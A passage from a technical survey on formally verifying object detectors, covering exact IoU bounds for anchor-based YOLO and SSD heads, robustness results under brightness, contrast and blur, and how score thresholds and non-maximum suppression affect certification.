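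*SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) encodes the shift of a box's centre as a fraction of the anchor's width and the change in its size as a logarithm, which is decoded with an exponential. The centre is therefore a linear function of its offset, the easiest case for a verifier. Redmon and Farhadi dropped linear centres in YOLOv2 because a linear rule let any anchor's box land anywhere in the image, which made early training unstable. When they tried a linear rule again for YOLOv3, accuracy fell by a couple of points.

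The original YOLOv3 decodes boxes the same way YOLOv2 does. The rule in the table comes from a later version by the software company Ultralytics, whose code Brückner and colleagues used for training. In YOLOv2, a box's centre reaches the border of its cell only as the offset grows without limit, so objects centred near a border are hard to predict. The newer rule lets the centre move up to half a cell past the border and caps the box's width at four times the anchor's.

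### What straight-line bounds lose

A verifier could treat the decoding as extra network layers, as Elboher and colleagues did with the IoU condition. It would then have to bound every exponential and logistic function above and below with straight lines.

Under YOLOv2's rule, an anchor 20 pixels wide with a width offset between −1 and 1 gives a decoded width between 7.4 and 54.4 pixels. The tightest straight line above the curve joins its two ends, and at an offset of 0 this line allows a width of 30.9 pixels where the true width is 20. For offsets between −0.1 and 0.1, the error at 0 is only 0.1 pixels. The error grows roughly with the square of the interval's length, so it is largest early in branch and bound, when the intervals are still long. Splitting neurons reduces the error by shortening the intervals, but some error remains because the function is still curved.

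Converting centre and width to edges can also lose precision, because the left edge (centre minus half the width) and the right edge (centre plus half the width) depend on the same two numbers. Suppose the true box again runs from 40 to 60 on both axes, the predicted centre lies in [49, 51] and the sides are between 18 and 22 pixels long. The left edge then lies in [38, 42] and the right edge in [58, 62]. These are the intervals from the earlier example, for which the exact vertex calculation of Cohen and colleagues gives a worst IoU of 0.64. But that worst box runs from 42 to 58, which makes it 16 pixels wide, and no offset in the allowed range produces a width below 18.

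### Limits on the sum and difference of two edges

IoUCert avoids both losses. Each decoding function is strictly monotonic in its own offset, so decoding the two ends of the offset interval gives the exact interval for the centre or width, without linear bounds. In YOLOv2, for example, an offset between −0.105 and 0.095 on a 20-pixel anchor gives widths from 18 to 22 pixels. With 32-pixel cells, a centre offset between 0.125 and 0.38 in column 1 gives centres from 49 to 51 pixels.

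The next step rewrites these limits in terms of the edges z₀ (left) and z₂ (right). Their sum is twice the centre and their difference is the width, so

L₁ ≤ z₀ + z₂ ≤ U₁  and  L₂ ≤ z₂ − z₀ ≤ U₂

In the example, the sum lies between 98 and 102 and the difference between 18 and 22. On a graph of z₂ against z₀, separate intervals for the two edges form an upright square. The limits on the sum and difference form a smaller square inside it, turned by 45 degrees and with half the area. The four excluded corners contain boxes that are too narrow, too wide, too far left or too far right.

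Brückner and colleagues then look for the lowest and highest IoU over this region and a similar one for the vertical axis. In the example, the worst box measures 18 × 18 pixels and lies inside the object, so the IoU is 324/400 = 0.81. The new limits are therefore enough to prove that the box meets a required IoU of 0.75, whereas separate edge intervals give "unknown".

The decoded width is always positive, so the region never contains the collapsed boxes that force the vertex method's bound to zero when the intervals of two opposite edges overlap. The bound also improves for the imaginary network from the last section, which slides its box by up to two pixels without resizing it. Its width interval is the single value 20, and IoUCert finds the true worst IoU of 0.68.

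The bound is still somewhat loose because the calculation treats the offsets as independent. Suppose a network always puts the left and lower edges at 40 while the other two move together between 60 and 64. The true worst IoU is 0.694, but the intervals for centre and width also allow a box from 42 to 62, which lowers the bound to 0.681.

### Why 169 boxes are enough

The argument in Cohen et al. relies on moving one edge at a time to an end of its interval. In the tilted region, an edge that moves alone may hit a slanted border before reaching that end, so the argument no longer leads to a corner.

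A different argument works. Fix the vertical edges and let only z₀ and z₂ change. The formula for the overlap changes when the left edge crosses its true position g₀ or the right edge crosses its true position g₂. Between these crossings, as long as the boxes touch, the overlap and the union both change linearly along any straight path. The IoU therefore has the form

(a + bt) / (c + dt)

where t is the distance along the path. The slope of this ratio has the same sign as bc − ad, which does not depend on t. The IoU therefore rises along the whole path, falls along the whole path or stays constant. Starting from any box, we can move in a direction that does not make the IoU worse for our purpose until we meet a border or one of the lines z₀ = g₀ and z₂ = g₂, then follow that line until it meets another. An optimum therefore always exists at a crossing of two lines. If some boxes miss the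 object altogether, the minimum is zero, and a corner of the region attains it. Brückner and colleagues prove the same result with partial derivatives, one case at a time.

There are 13 candidate points on each axis:

- the true position (g₀, g₂);
- the four corners of the region;
- the four points where the line z₀ = g₀ meets the lines through the borders;
- the four points where z₂ = g₂ meets them.

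The same argument applies to the vertical axis, so the method checks 13 × 13 = 169 pairs. It skips any pair that lies outside the limits or does not form a valid box.

In the running example, the limits are symmetric around the true box and all eight border crossings coincide with corners. Only five different points remain on each axis, and they combine into six kinds of box:

| Sides of the predicted box | Overlap | Union | IoU |
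| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 × 18 | 324 | 400 | 0.810 |
| 18 × 22 | 360 | 436 | 0.826 |
| 22 × 22 | 400 | 484 | 0.826 |
| 18 × 20, true position on the longer side | 360 | 400 | 0.900 |
| 22 × 20, true position on the shorter side | 400 | 440 | 0.909 |
| 20 × 20, true position on both sides | 400 | 400 | 1.000 |

A proof of robustness doesn't need the full list of candidates. With the vertical edges fixed, the boxes whose IoU is at least some level form a convex set, so if all four corners reach that level, every box between them does too. The minimum is therefore always at one of 4 × 4 = 16 corner pairs. The other candidates matter for the maximum, which the verifier uses to show that a detection fails. The printed pseudocode starts the lower bound at 0 and the upper bound at 1, but these values have to be swapped for a running minimum and maximum.

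### Heads on several grids

SSD and YOLOv3 predict boxes from several grids at once, using fine grids for small objects and coarse grids for large ones. Liu and colleagues attached prediction heads to six layers of SSD, each with four or six anchors per position. In their general scheme, the anchors grow from a fifth of the image's size on the finest grid to nine tenths on the coarsest.

Brückner and colleagues verified YOLOv3-tiny, a reduced version of YOLOv3 with two prediction heads instead of three. One head divides the image into 16-pixel cells and the other into 32-pixel cells, and each head uses three anchors per cell. A 64 × 64 pixel image therefore has a 4 × 4 grid and a 2 × 2 grid, which makes 60 candidate boxes, while a 128 × 128 pixel image has 240. The anchors come from clustering the runway boxes in the LARD dataset. At the smaller resolution, they range from 13 × 13 to 43 ×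 39 pixels.

Using several prediction heads doesn't change the mathematics of the IoU calculation. Bound propagation already handles each head's outputs, and the decoding formula only needs the right anchor and cell size for each box. After decoding, all boxes use the same pixel coordinates, and the same 169 checks apply to each one. Checking all 240 boxes would take only about 40,000 simple calculations. IoUCert checks fewer because it considers only boxes that could have the highest score, a choice the next section explains.

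The calculation runs inside Venus, an existing verifier, as a custom final layer. Venus computes an interval for every raw output, much as CROWN does, and the custom layer converts these intervals into bounds on the IoU and the score. If the bounds don't decide the query, Venus uses branch and bound.

### Making the rest of the network easier to bound

None of this works unless the intervals for the offsets are narrow, and most of their width comes from the layers before the heads. YOLOv3 uses LeakyReLU, a variant of ReLU that leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small factor α. As with ReLU, a verifier has to enclose LeakyReLU between two lines when its input can be either positive or negative.

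If the input runs from l to u, the best upper line joins the two ends of the function. The lower line must pass through zero with a slope between α and 1. Earlier work always chose α. Brückner and colleagues choose the slope that leaves the smallest area between the line and the function, which is α if u < |l| and 1 otherwise. For α = 0.1 and an input between −2 and 5, a lower slope of 0.1 leaves an area of 15.75 between the upper and lower lines, while a slope of 1 leaves 6.3, which is 60% less. The smallest area at one neuron doesn't guarantee the best bound at the output, so the tool can also adjust the slopes by gradient descent. Brückner and colleagues don't measure how many verdicts depend on this choice.

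Pooling layers, which shrink the image features between convolutions, were harder to handle. Standard detectors use max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window. The position of the largest value can change within the perturbation set, so the verifier has to relax this operation too. Average pooling takes the mean of the window, which is linear and needs no relaxation.

Brückner and colleagues therefore replaced max pooling with average pooling in their SSD and YOLOv3 networks. To see what this cost, they trained YOLOv3-tiny both ways on runway images of 64 × 64 pixels. They measured accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), a standard score that falls when a detector misses objects or reports spurious ones. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, average pooling reached 86.6% and max pooling 86.9%. Averaged over stricter thresholds, the scores were 40.9% and 41.7%. The verdicts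 differed far more:

| Perturbation and size | Average pooling: robust / not robust / timeout | Max pooling: robust / not robust / timeout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness, 0.1 | 100% / 0% / 0% | 82% / 0% / 18% |
| Brightness, 0.3 | 100% / 0% / 0% | 30% / 4% / 66% |
| Contrast, 0.3 | 100% / 0% / 0% | 12% / 0% / 88% |
| Horizontal blur, 1.0 | 90% / 10% / 0% | 58% / 2% / 40% |

The table shows that modifying a network can make it much easier to verify while lowering its accuracy by less than one point. Any proof then applies only to the modified network, so an engineer who wants the guarantee has to deploy that version. The table doesn't show that max pooling makes a detector less robust, because most of the missing proofs are timeouts.

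### Verdicts for brightness, contrast and blur

The main experiments used 50 images per network. The SSD network and both YOLOv3 networks detect runways in LARD images. The YOLOv2 network is the small one from the verification competition, which takes 52 × 52 pixel Pascal VOC images. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* notes that this network's developers used adversarial training, which tends to make a network more robust. Ladner and colleagues list the same benchmark for 2026. Unlike the competition's condition, IoUCert's also requires the box to be in the right place.

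For the runway networks, Brückner and colleagues chose images on which the detector was already correct. A share of 80% therefore means 80% of the correct detections, and the images a network gets wrong don't lower its share.

Cohen and colleagues define a contrast change as multiplying every pixel by the same factor, so like a brightness change it depends on a single number. Motion blur, which imitates a shaking camera, is harder to model. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, describe it with a strength z that runs from 0 (the sharp image) to 1 (full blur). In their smallest diagonal example, each new pixel is a weighted average that gives the old pixel weight 1 − 2z/3 and two diagonal neighbours weight z/3 each. For a given photograph, every new pixel is a linear function of z, so one linear layer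 in front of the network describes the blur exactly. The averages are symmetric, so the object doesn't move and the true box can stay fixed.

The table shows the percentage of images that IoUCert proved robust. For the YOLOv3 networks, the blur is horizontal and spans five pixels.

| Perturbation | Network | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | SSD, 128 × 128 | 80 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
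| Brightness | YOLOv2, 52 × 52 | 94 | 56 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | YOLOv3, 64 × 64 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 72 | 56 |
| Brightness | YOLOv3, 128 × 128 | 100 | 84 | 80 | 46 | 24 |
| Contrast | SSD, 128 × 128 | 84 | 60 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | YOLOv2, 52 × 52 | 100 | 96 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | YOLOv3, 64 × 64 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| Contrast | YOLOv3, 128 × 128 | 100 | 86 | 80 | 70 | 0 |
| Blur | YOLOv3, 64 × 64 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 90 |
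| Blur | YOLOv3, 128 × 128 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

Almost all the other images have counterexamples. The networks with the chosen architecture account for 5,600 queries, including those for smaller perturbations and three more blur directions. Only three queries timed out, all for SSD with a brightness change of 0.5. In the other blur directions, the share of proofs at full strength was between 86% and 96%.

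These perturbations are much larger than those in the first detector studies. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a brightness change of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels, whereas Cohen and colleagues reported proofs at about 1.5 grey levels. But each of these perturbation sets has only one degree of freedom, and Brückner and Lomuscio note that high-dimensional sets such as white noise are normally harder to verify. The IoUCert study gives no results for white noise, so it doesn't show how well the method would work for such perturbations on an anchor-based detector.

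If contrast works by multiplication, a contrast change of 1.0 probably allows a factor of zero, which turns the whole image black and would explain why every network failed on every image at that size. IoUCert still proved 56% of the smaller YOLOv3 network's detections robust to a brightness change of 1.0, even though that change should turn the image white. The perturbation probably doesn't cap pixel values at 1, so the network can still detect the runway in an image with values up to 2. A real camera saturates, so such a proof is weak evidence of robustness to overexposure.

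SSD was the most fragile network. It failed on one image in 25 after a brightness change of 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels. At 0.3, it kept 18% of its detections, against 84% for YOLOv3 on the same dataset at the same resolution. The two networks differ in both training and architecture, so the experiment doesn't identify the cause of the gap. With only 50 images, the estimates are also imprecise. YOLOv3's 42 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true share of about 71% to 92%.

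The more accurate of the two YOLOv3 networks was less robust to changes in brightness and contrast. It takes 128 × 128 pixel images and has an mAP of 98.8% at an IoU threshold of 0.5, compared with 86.6% for the network for smaller images. The comparison is a little uneven because the smaller images were cropped so that every runway measured at least 10 pixels.

### How much the tighter IoU bound helps

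To test their new bound, Brückner and colleagues put the older bound from Cohen and colleagues into the same verifier. They recorded the IoU intervals for all candidate boxes while verifying SSD under a brightness change of 0.02. The new intervals were 51% to 65% shorter on average, depending on the length of the old ones.

The new bound's shorter intervals avoided more than 95% of the further splits where the old interval was longer than 0.5, but fewer than 1% where it was shorter. The threshold of 0.5 probably explains this difference. If the best possible IoU is close to 1, an interval shorter than 0.5 already stays above the threshold, so shortening it further does not change the result.

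Over complete verification runs, the two bounds performed about equally well. In the best case for the new bound, SSD with a contrast change of 0.02, the verifier explored 14% fewer branches and took 5% less time. With a brightness change of 0.05, it explored 3.6% fewer branches but took 3.8% longer, because each branch took longer to process. Timing differences this small may be noise, since the times also differed by about 5% at a brightness change of 1.0, where both bounds led to the same branches.

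This result seems to conflict with the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, in which a better IoU bound raised the share of cases proved from 25% to 97%. But they used a single round of bound propagation with no splitting, so a proof failed whenever the bound was too loose. Branch and bound can make up for a loose IoU bound by splitting a few more times, at least when the perturbation has only one degree of freedom. The 0.81 in the running example improves on 0.64, but on these benchmarks the older bound would have given nearly the same results.

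None of these comparisons tests relaxing the exponential and logistic functions with straight lines. The argument for decoding the endpoints of each interval exactly is convincing, but the study doesn't measure how many additional proofs this makes possible.

### Anchor-free heads and attention

Many newer YOLO versions have no anchor boxes. Their heads typically predict the distances from a fixed point to the four sides of the box. If the network outputs each distance directly, the geometry is simpler for a verifier because each edge depends on its own output. Separate edge intervals then no longer include impossible widths, and the 16 vertices used by Cohen and colleagues give the exact minimum for those intervals.

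YOLOv8 and several related versions complicate this by predicting, for each box edge, a score for each of 16 possible distances. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the decoded distance is the weighted average. Each edge depends on 16 raw outputs, so decoding the two ends of a single interval is not enough. An exact bound still looks feasible. Raising a distance's score moves the average toward that distance, so the average is smallest when the short distances have their highest scores and the long ones their lowest. A verifier would only have to try the 17 places where the scores could switch from highest to lowest.

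The layers before the head are a bigger obstacle. Many recent YOLO networks use SiLU, a smooth activation function equal to x·σ(x), which splitting at zero does not make linear. Some also contain attention layers, which let each part of the image draw on information from other parts. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) writes the output of a simple attention layer as

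Attn(X) = A(X)·X·W

where the rows of X represent parts of the image, W is a fixed matrix of weights, and A(X) contains the softmax of scores that compare the parts with each other. A verifier has to bound the scores, which usually multiply two quantities that both depend on the image. It then has to bound the softmax, which involves exponentials and a division, and finally the product of A(X) and X. Each step adds its own error.

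For a classifier with such a layer, the paper proves robustness by showing that the scores keep their order and the output cannot drift far enough to change the class. For a simpler kind of attention, it uses a dominance condition, which requires one part to always receive at least ρ times as much weight as all the others together. That part's share is then at least ρ/(1 + ρ), or at least 90% when ρ = 9. A detector needs a tighter limit on the effect of the other 10%, because even a small drift moves the box, and the proof has to show that the IoU stays above the threshold.

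Lébé and colleagues faced a related problem when they tried to build robustness into a detector by limiting how strongly each layer can amplify a change in its input. They ruled out attention-based detectors because limiting self-attention in this way is still an open problem, and they found the building blocks of newer YOLO networks harder to control. They chose SSD but left the part that predicts box offsets unconstrained.

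## How are score thresholds and non-maximum suppression handled?

A detector may compute an accurate box and then discard it, because the score threshold and NMS determine which boxes reach the final output. The bounds described so far cover only where each candidate box can lie.

The score threshold is easy to handle on its own. The logistic function always increases, so a confidence score of at least 0.25 means a raw output of at least −1.10, and a verifier can compare its bounds on the raw output with −1.10 directly. Suppose three boxes have score intervals of [0.3, 0.6], [0.05, 0.2] and [0.2, 0.4]. With a threshold of 0.25, the first box always passes, the second never passes, and only the third needs further work. If the detector multiplies the confidence score by a class probability, the verifier can bound the product by multiplying the two lower bounds together and the two upper bounds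 together, since neither number is ever negative.

### How a small change in score can delete two cars

NMS is much harder. Take two cars, one partly hidden behind the other, and three candidate boxes labelled "car". All three boxes are 20 pixels tall and at the same vertical position. L fits the left car exactly, R fits the right car exactly, and M straddles the two.

| Box | From left to right | Score | IoU with left car | IoU with right car |
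| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L | 26 to 46 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.18 |
| M | 33 to 53 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| R | 40 to 60 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 1 |

Suppose NMS deletes any box whose IoU with a kept box is at least 0.45. When M's score is 0.80, NMS keeps L, deletes M and then keeps R, so the detector finds both cars. If M's score rises to 0.82, NMS keeps M first and deletes both L and R. M has an IoU of only 0.48 with each car, so the detector misses both if a match requires an IoU of 0.5.

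Non-maximum suppression removed R even though no box moved, no score crossed the threshold, and nothing about R changed. Whether R is kept depends on which of two other boxes scores higher. Bound propagation gives loose bounds for this kind of jump, because straight lines that enclose it have to span its full height.

A verifier could instead consider every possible order of the scores, but ten boxes already have 3,628,800 orders, and for YOLOv2's 845 boxes the number of orders has more than 2,100 digits. Most of those boxes never pass the threshold and many orders lead to the same output, but the remaining cases are still far too many to list, especially as the overlaps between boxes can change along with the scores.

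### Attacks on NMS

Attackers can also make NMS fail by targeting it directly. *Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) altered images so that detectors assigned high confidence to huge numbers of tiny boxes. NMS deletes only boxes that overlap, and these hardly did, so most of them remained. The false positive rate rose to 99.9% and mAP fell to 0. The attack also worked from a printed poster.

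*Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi et al., 2022) used the same weakness to slow a detector down. Adding one fixed pattern to every image produced so many phantom boxes that NMS took much longer. Processing time rose by 45%, and in a video test the frame rate fell from about 40 frames per second to about 16. Random noise of the same strength didn't slow NMS at all, so testing with it would have missed the weakness.

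Shapira and colleagues describe the worst-case complexity of NMS as factorial in the number of boxes. That seems too high. If NMS deletes no boxes, it makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n boxes, which is quadratic. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) also describes the worst case as quadratic.

The detector still found 77% of the original objects under the *Phantom Sponges* attack. A proof that the detector misses no objects would therefore still allow much of what this attack does. Ruling out phantom boxes requires a separate condition, which only some published treatments of NMS include.

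### Picking the highest-scoring box

The networks verified by Cohen and colleagues and by Elboher and colleagues output a single box, so they need no NMS. IoUCert, by Brückner and colleagues, handles detectors that output many candidate boxes. It assumes that the image contains one object and that post-processing picks the highest-scoring box above the threshold. The verifier computes only an interval for each score, so it may be unable to determine which box scores highest. It therefore keeps every box whose upper score bound is at least the largest lower bound among all the boxes.

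| Box | Score interval | Can it have the top score? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | [0.5, 0.9] | yes, because 0.9 is above 0.7 |
| 2 | [0.7, 0.8] | yes, because 0.8 is above 0.7 |
| 3 | [0.2, 0.6] | no, because box 2 always scores at least 0.7 |

Box 3 can never have the top score, so its position doesn't matter. Boxes 1 and 2 must each have the right class, and the lowest IoU of each with the true box must be at least τ. The top score is always between 0.7 and 0.9, so a threshold of 0.6 would never remove the top-scoring box. Box 1 can score as low as 0.5, but box 2 has the top score whenever box 1 falls below the threshold.

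The verifier returns "not robust" if every candidate is certain to be misplaced, if every candidate has the wrong class, or if even the highest possible score falls below the threshold. In mixed cases, it splits the query. A split that narrows box 1's interval to [0.5, 0.65] removes box 1 from the candidate list, so the result then depends only on box 2. When the list is very long, a proof is unlikely to succeed, so the verifier can split again without computing IoU bounds.

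Separate score intervals don't show how the scores move together. Suppose a badly placed box always scores 0.05 less than a good one. If the good box's score ranges from 0.70 to 0.80, the bad box's ranges from 0.65 to 0.75. The intervals overlap, so the bad box stays on the list even though it can never have the higher score. A verifier could remove it by bounding the difference between the two scores, as verifiers do for classifiers, but IoUCert relies on further splitting instead.

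### Does the single-box assumption lose generality?

Brückner and colleagues argue that the assumption loses no generality because their strict one-object condition allows only one box in the final output.

NMS never deletes the box with the highest score overall, so if it leaves only one box, that is the top-scoring box. Whenever that box is correct, picking the top-scoring box without NMS gives the same correct output. If NMS leaves several boxes, the output is wrong by definition, but the top-scoring box may still be correct. Brückner and colleagues conclude that picking the top-scoring box is at least as accurate as any other post-processing.

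This is true, but a proof of robustness needs the opposite implication. Even if a verifier shows that the top box is right for every image in the perturbation set, the output of NMS may still be wrong. Suppose the top box lies on the runway with a score of 0.8, and another box lies on a taxiway with a score of 0.3. Picking the top box returns only the runway, but NMS would return both boxes, since both scores exceed the threshold of 0.15 used for the SSD network in their experiments. Returning both is a failure under the strict definition.

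How far a verdict about the top box carries over to the same network with ordinary NMS depends on the property:

| Verdict for the top box | Exactly one box remains, and it is right | At least one right box remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust | may still fail | holds |
| Not robust | fails | may still hold |

A "robust" verdict still holds after NMS if the aim is only to rule out a missed object, since NMS always keeps the top box. For the strict property, the same bounds could be used to check also that every other box either stays below the score threshold or has the same class as the top box and is certain to overlap it enough for NMS to delete it.

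A simpler remedy is to deploy a detector that returns only its top box, as the SSD network in these experiments does. That seems reasonable for an aircraft approaching a single runway, but it would be useless on a street with several cars. Brückner and colleagues leave multiple objects and the interactions within NMS to future work.

### The safe set

*Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) includes NMS in its analysis. It first uses random samples to estimate an interval for each network output, then checks NMS deterministically over those intervals. The next section covers the guarantees for the estimation step.

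They describe NMS by its result and not by its loop. Let ι be the score threshold and η the overlap limit, which are 0.25 and 0.45 in their experiments. The output of NMS then obeys three rules:

1. Every kept box scores at least ι.
2. If NMS deletes a box that scores at least ι, it keeps some other box of the same class that scores at least as high and has an IoU of at least η with the deleted one.
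3. Two kept boxes of the same class have an IoU below η.

The order in which the loop visits the boxes no longer appears. Liu and colleagues then look for a box that NMS can delete only in favour of another good box. For a true object G, the *safe set* contains box i if two clauses hold for every output that the intervals allow:

- **Always right.** Box i has G's class, scores at least ι, and has an IoU of at least τ with G.
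- **No bad rival.** No other box of G's class scores at least ι, scores at least as high as box i, overlaps box i with an IoU of at least η, and yet has an IoU below τ with G.

If the safe set contains even one box i, the detector can't miss G for any output within the intervals. If NMS keeps i, the final output contains a right box. If NMS deletes i, then by rule 2 it keeps a box n of the same class that scores at least as high as i and overlaps i by at least η. By rule 1, n also scores at least ι. If n had an IoU below τ with G, it would be a bad rival, which the second clause rules out. So n has an IoU of at least τ with G, and the final output again contains a right box.

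The proof avoids the enormous number of orders by comparing boxes only in pairs, without establishing which box survives. Tied scores cause no difficulty because rule 2 and the second clause both allow them.

### Three boxes worked through

In this example, the true object spans 40 to 60 on both axes, and τ is 0.5. Three boxes certainly have the right class, and each is the true box shifted horizontally by a fixed amount. To keep the arithmetic short, only their scores vary.

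| Box | From left to right | Score interval | IoU with the object | IoU with A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 to 60 | [0.70, 0.85] | 1 | – |
| B | 36 to 56 | [0.65, 0.90] | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| C | 47 to 67 | [0.30, 0.60] | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Box A is always correct. B can outscore and delete A, but B is not a bad rival because its IoU with the object is 0.67. C would be a bad rival if it could outscore A, but its score never exceeds 0.60. A is therefore in the safe set. B is also in the safe set because its only possible rival is A. C is not in the set because its IoU with the object is below 0.5.

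Liu and colleagues also compute a guaranteed minimum for the surviving box's IoU with the object. For each box, they take the lower of its own worst IoU with the object and the worst such IoU of any box that could delete it. For A, these are 1 and 0.67, so the guaranteed IoU is 0.67. This is the true worst case in this example, since B can in fact delete A.

The example also shows how little the guarantee covers, since the detector can report a spurious box even though the safe set is not empty and the object is never missed. When A has the top score, NMS deletes B and C and returns one perfect box. When B has the top score, NMS deletes A but keeps C, because B and C have an IoU of only 0.29, and C appears in the final output as a spurious box.

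Whether a bad rival can exist depends partly on the overlap limit. The quantity 1 − IoU behaves like a distance and obeys the triangle inequality, so for any boxes n and i,

IoU(n, G) ≥ IoU(n, i) + IoU(i, G) − 1

With η = 0.45, even a perfect box i guarantees only that a box able to delete it has an IoU of at least 0.45 with the object, just short of the usual requirement of 0.5. With η = 0.6, any box that can delete a box of IoU 0.9 must itself have an IoU of at least 0.5, so the second clause holds automatically. However, NMS leaves more duplicates when the limit is higher. In *Learning non-maximum suppression*, Hosang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) describe how a fixed limit forces a similar trade-off in detection generally, between finding every object and avoiding false reports.

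### An empty safe set is not a failure

The three car boxes from earlier show why. If L, M and R have fixed scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, NMS keeps L, deletes M as a result, and then keeps R, which fits the right car exactly. The detector therefore finds that car, and would still find it if the scores changed slightly.

The safe set for the right car is nevertheless empty. L and M are both misplaced. R is always correct, but M is a bad rival because it outscores R, overlaps it with an IoU of 0.48, and has an IoU of only 0.48 with the car. The second clause does not account for L, which deletes M before M can delete R. Checking boxes in pairs keeps the method computationally tractable, but it misses interactions among three boxes.

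The intervals add another source of false alarms because they may allow a bad box to outscore a good one even though the network never produces those two scores for the same image. A safe set also requires one box that is good for the whole perturbation set, but a detector may find an object with one box in dark images and another in bright ones.

When the safe set stays empty, Liu and colleagues' procedure eventually returns "unsafe", either because the suspect output seems close to one that the network can produce or because the procedure has reached its refinement limit. "Unknown" would be a better name for this result, since in the car example the suspect output is the network's real output and contains a correct box. Running ordinary NMS on each suspect output would catch cases like this with very little extra computation.

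### How a solver checks the clauses

The score intervals in the three-box example could be compared by hand. In a real detector, box positions vary too, so the verifier may have to measure the overlap between two boxes that can both move. Liu and colleagues formulate the problem as a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program and use Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, to solve it. "Mixed-integer" means that some variables are yes-or-no choices, and "quadratically constrained" means that the conditions may multiply two variables.

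The centre, width, height, score and class probabilities of each box become variables, with the estimated intervals as their limits. The edges are then simple sums, such as the centre minus half the width. The width of an overlap is max(0, E), where E is the smaller of the two right edges minus the larger of the two left edges. A yes-or-no variable b and a large constant K express this maximum, which we can call a, through four inequalities:

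a ≥ E,  a ≥ 0,  a ≤ E + K·b,  a ≤ K·(1 − b)

Setting b to 0 forces a to equal E, and setting b to 1 forces a to equal 0. If E is 13, b must be 0, because b = 1 would require a to be both 0 and at least 13. The overlap is then 13 pixels wide. If E is −5, only b = 1 is possible, and the overlap is 0. K must be at least as large as the largest absolute value E can take.

The areas multiply a width by a height, which is where the quadratic conditions come from. Liu and colleagues avoid the division as Elboher and colleagues did: the solver takes a trial value t and minimises

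overlap − t × union

If the minimum is not negative, the IoU never falls below t. The method starts with the range from 0 to 1 and keeps halving it until it knows the lowest IoU to within 10⁻⁵, which takes 17 rounds.

A YOLO network with three anchors per cell produces 25,200 candidate boxes for a 640 × 640 pixel image, which form more than 317 million pairs. The method sends almost none of these pairs to the solver, because it first discards boxes that can't have the right class and then, for each remaining box, skips other boxes that can't outscore it. Checking one true object against all the candidates took 4.9 seconds on average.

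The printed algorithm differs from the definition in two ways, one of which is that it computes the highest overlap between two boxes separately from the rival's lowest IoU with the object. It therefore raises a false alarm when a rival has a low IoU with the object at one end of its range and overlaps the good box only at the other end, which only makes the algorithm more conservative.

The other difference, which could matter more, is that the algorithm looks for rivals only among boxes whose class is uncertain, whereas the definition covers every box that can have the right class. If the example had only boxes A and C, and C could score up to 0.75, then C could delete A and become the only box left. C has an IoU of 0.48, so the detector could miss the object. Both boxes certainly have the right class, so the algorithm as printed would never test C as a rival and would report A as safe.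 This may be a slip in the listing, since the proof uses the full definition. Reimplementations should follow the definition.

### Spurious boxes and crowded scenes

The treatments therefore rule out different failures. For comparison, the table includes the competition's property, which Ladner and colleagues define on the raw outputs, before NMS.

| What the verifier proves | Missed or mislabelled object | Spurious box | Several objects |
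| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The network's only box is right | ruled out | ruled out | impossible to report |
| At least one raw box is right | ruled out only before NMS | not covered | not covered |
| The top-scoring box is right | ruled out | ruled out only if the detector returns no other box | not covered |
| The safe set is not empty | ruled out | not covered | one check per object |

Liu and colleagues sketch a separate check for spurious boxes, which requires every candidate that could pass the score threshold to have an IoU of at least τ with some true object. The check ignores NMS, so it also rejects detections where NMS would certainly delete the spurious box. It allows duplicate boxes on the same object and doesn't compare classes, which they handle in another check.

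They tried the spurious-box check on ten images with one network, YOLO11x. Under uniform noise, the check verified 92.31% of the cases that had shown no failure in a million random samples, and none of the cases that had failed. That share would fit 12 cases out of 13, so the result shows that the check can succeed but not how often it would on a larger set.

In a crowded scene, each true object gets its own safe set. If every set is non-empty, the detector misses no object anywhere within the intervals. One box could still count as a detection of two heavily overlapping objects, and the missed-object condition without NMS has the same loophole.

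Proofs are also likely to fail more often in crowds, and not always because of the method. A correct box on one car can be a bad rival for the box on the car next to it. This is sometimes a false alarm, as with L, M and R, but the danger can be real. If the exact boxes of two cars have an IoU above 0.45, NMS with the usual limit can't keep both. Bodla and colleagues' example of the two horses is a failure of this kind, and it occurs without any perturbation. Improving the verifier wouldn't produce a proof there, because the detector itself has to change.

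### Could NMS be encoded exactly?

The three rules are already close to an exact encoding. Each box would get a yes-or-no variable for "kept". A box is kept exactly when it passes the score threshold and no kept box of the same class both outscores it and overlaps it by at least η, with ties broken in a fixed way. In the car example, the variable for M would have to be "no", and the solver would correctly find that R is kept.

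Non-maximum suppression is difficult to encode exactly because there are so many pairs of boxes. YOLOv2's 845 boxes form 356,590 pairs, and each pair requires a score comparison and an overlap calculation. The YOLOv3-tiny networks that IoUCert verified have 60 or 240 candidate boxes, which form 1,770 or 28,680 pairs. An exact encoding looks feasible at that size, particularly after removing boxes that never pass the score threshold.

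Nobody seems to have published a way to formally verify non-maximum suppression (NMS) in a full detector by late 2026. The work on certified detectors that Lébé and colleagues discuss in July 2026 instead bounds the IoU of a single object, trains a runway detector with interval bound propagation (IBP), or uses randomized smoothing. In 2017, Hosang and colleagues trained a neural network to perform NMS from the boxes and scores alone. This might help because it would at least replace the hand-written loop with layers that a verifier can process.

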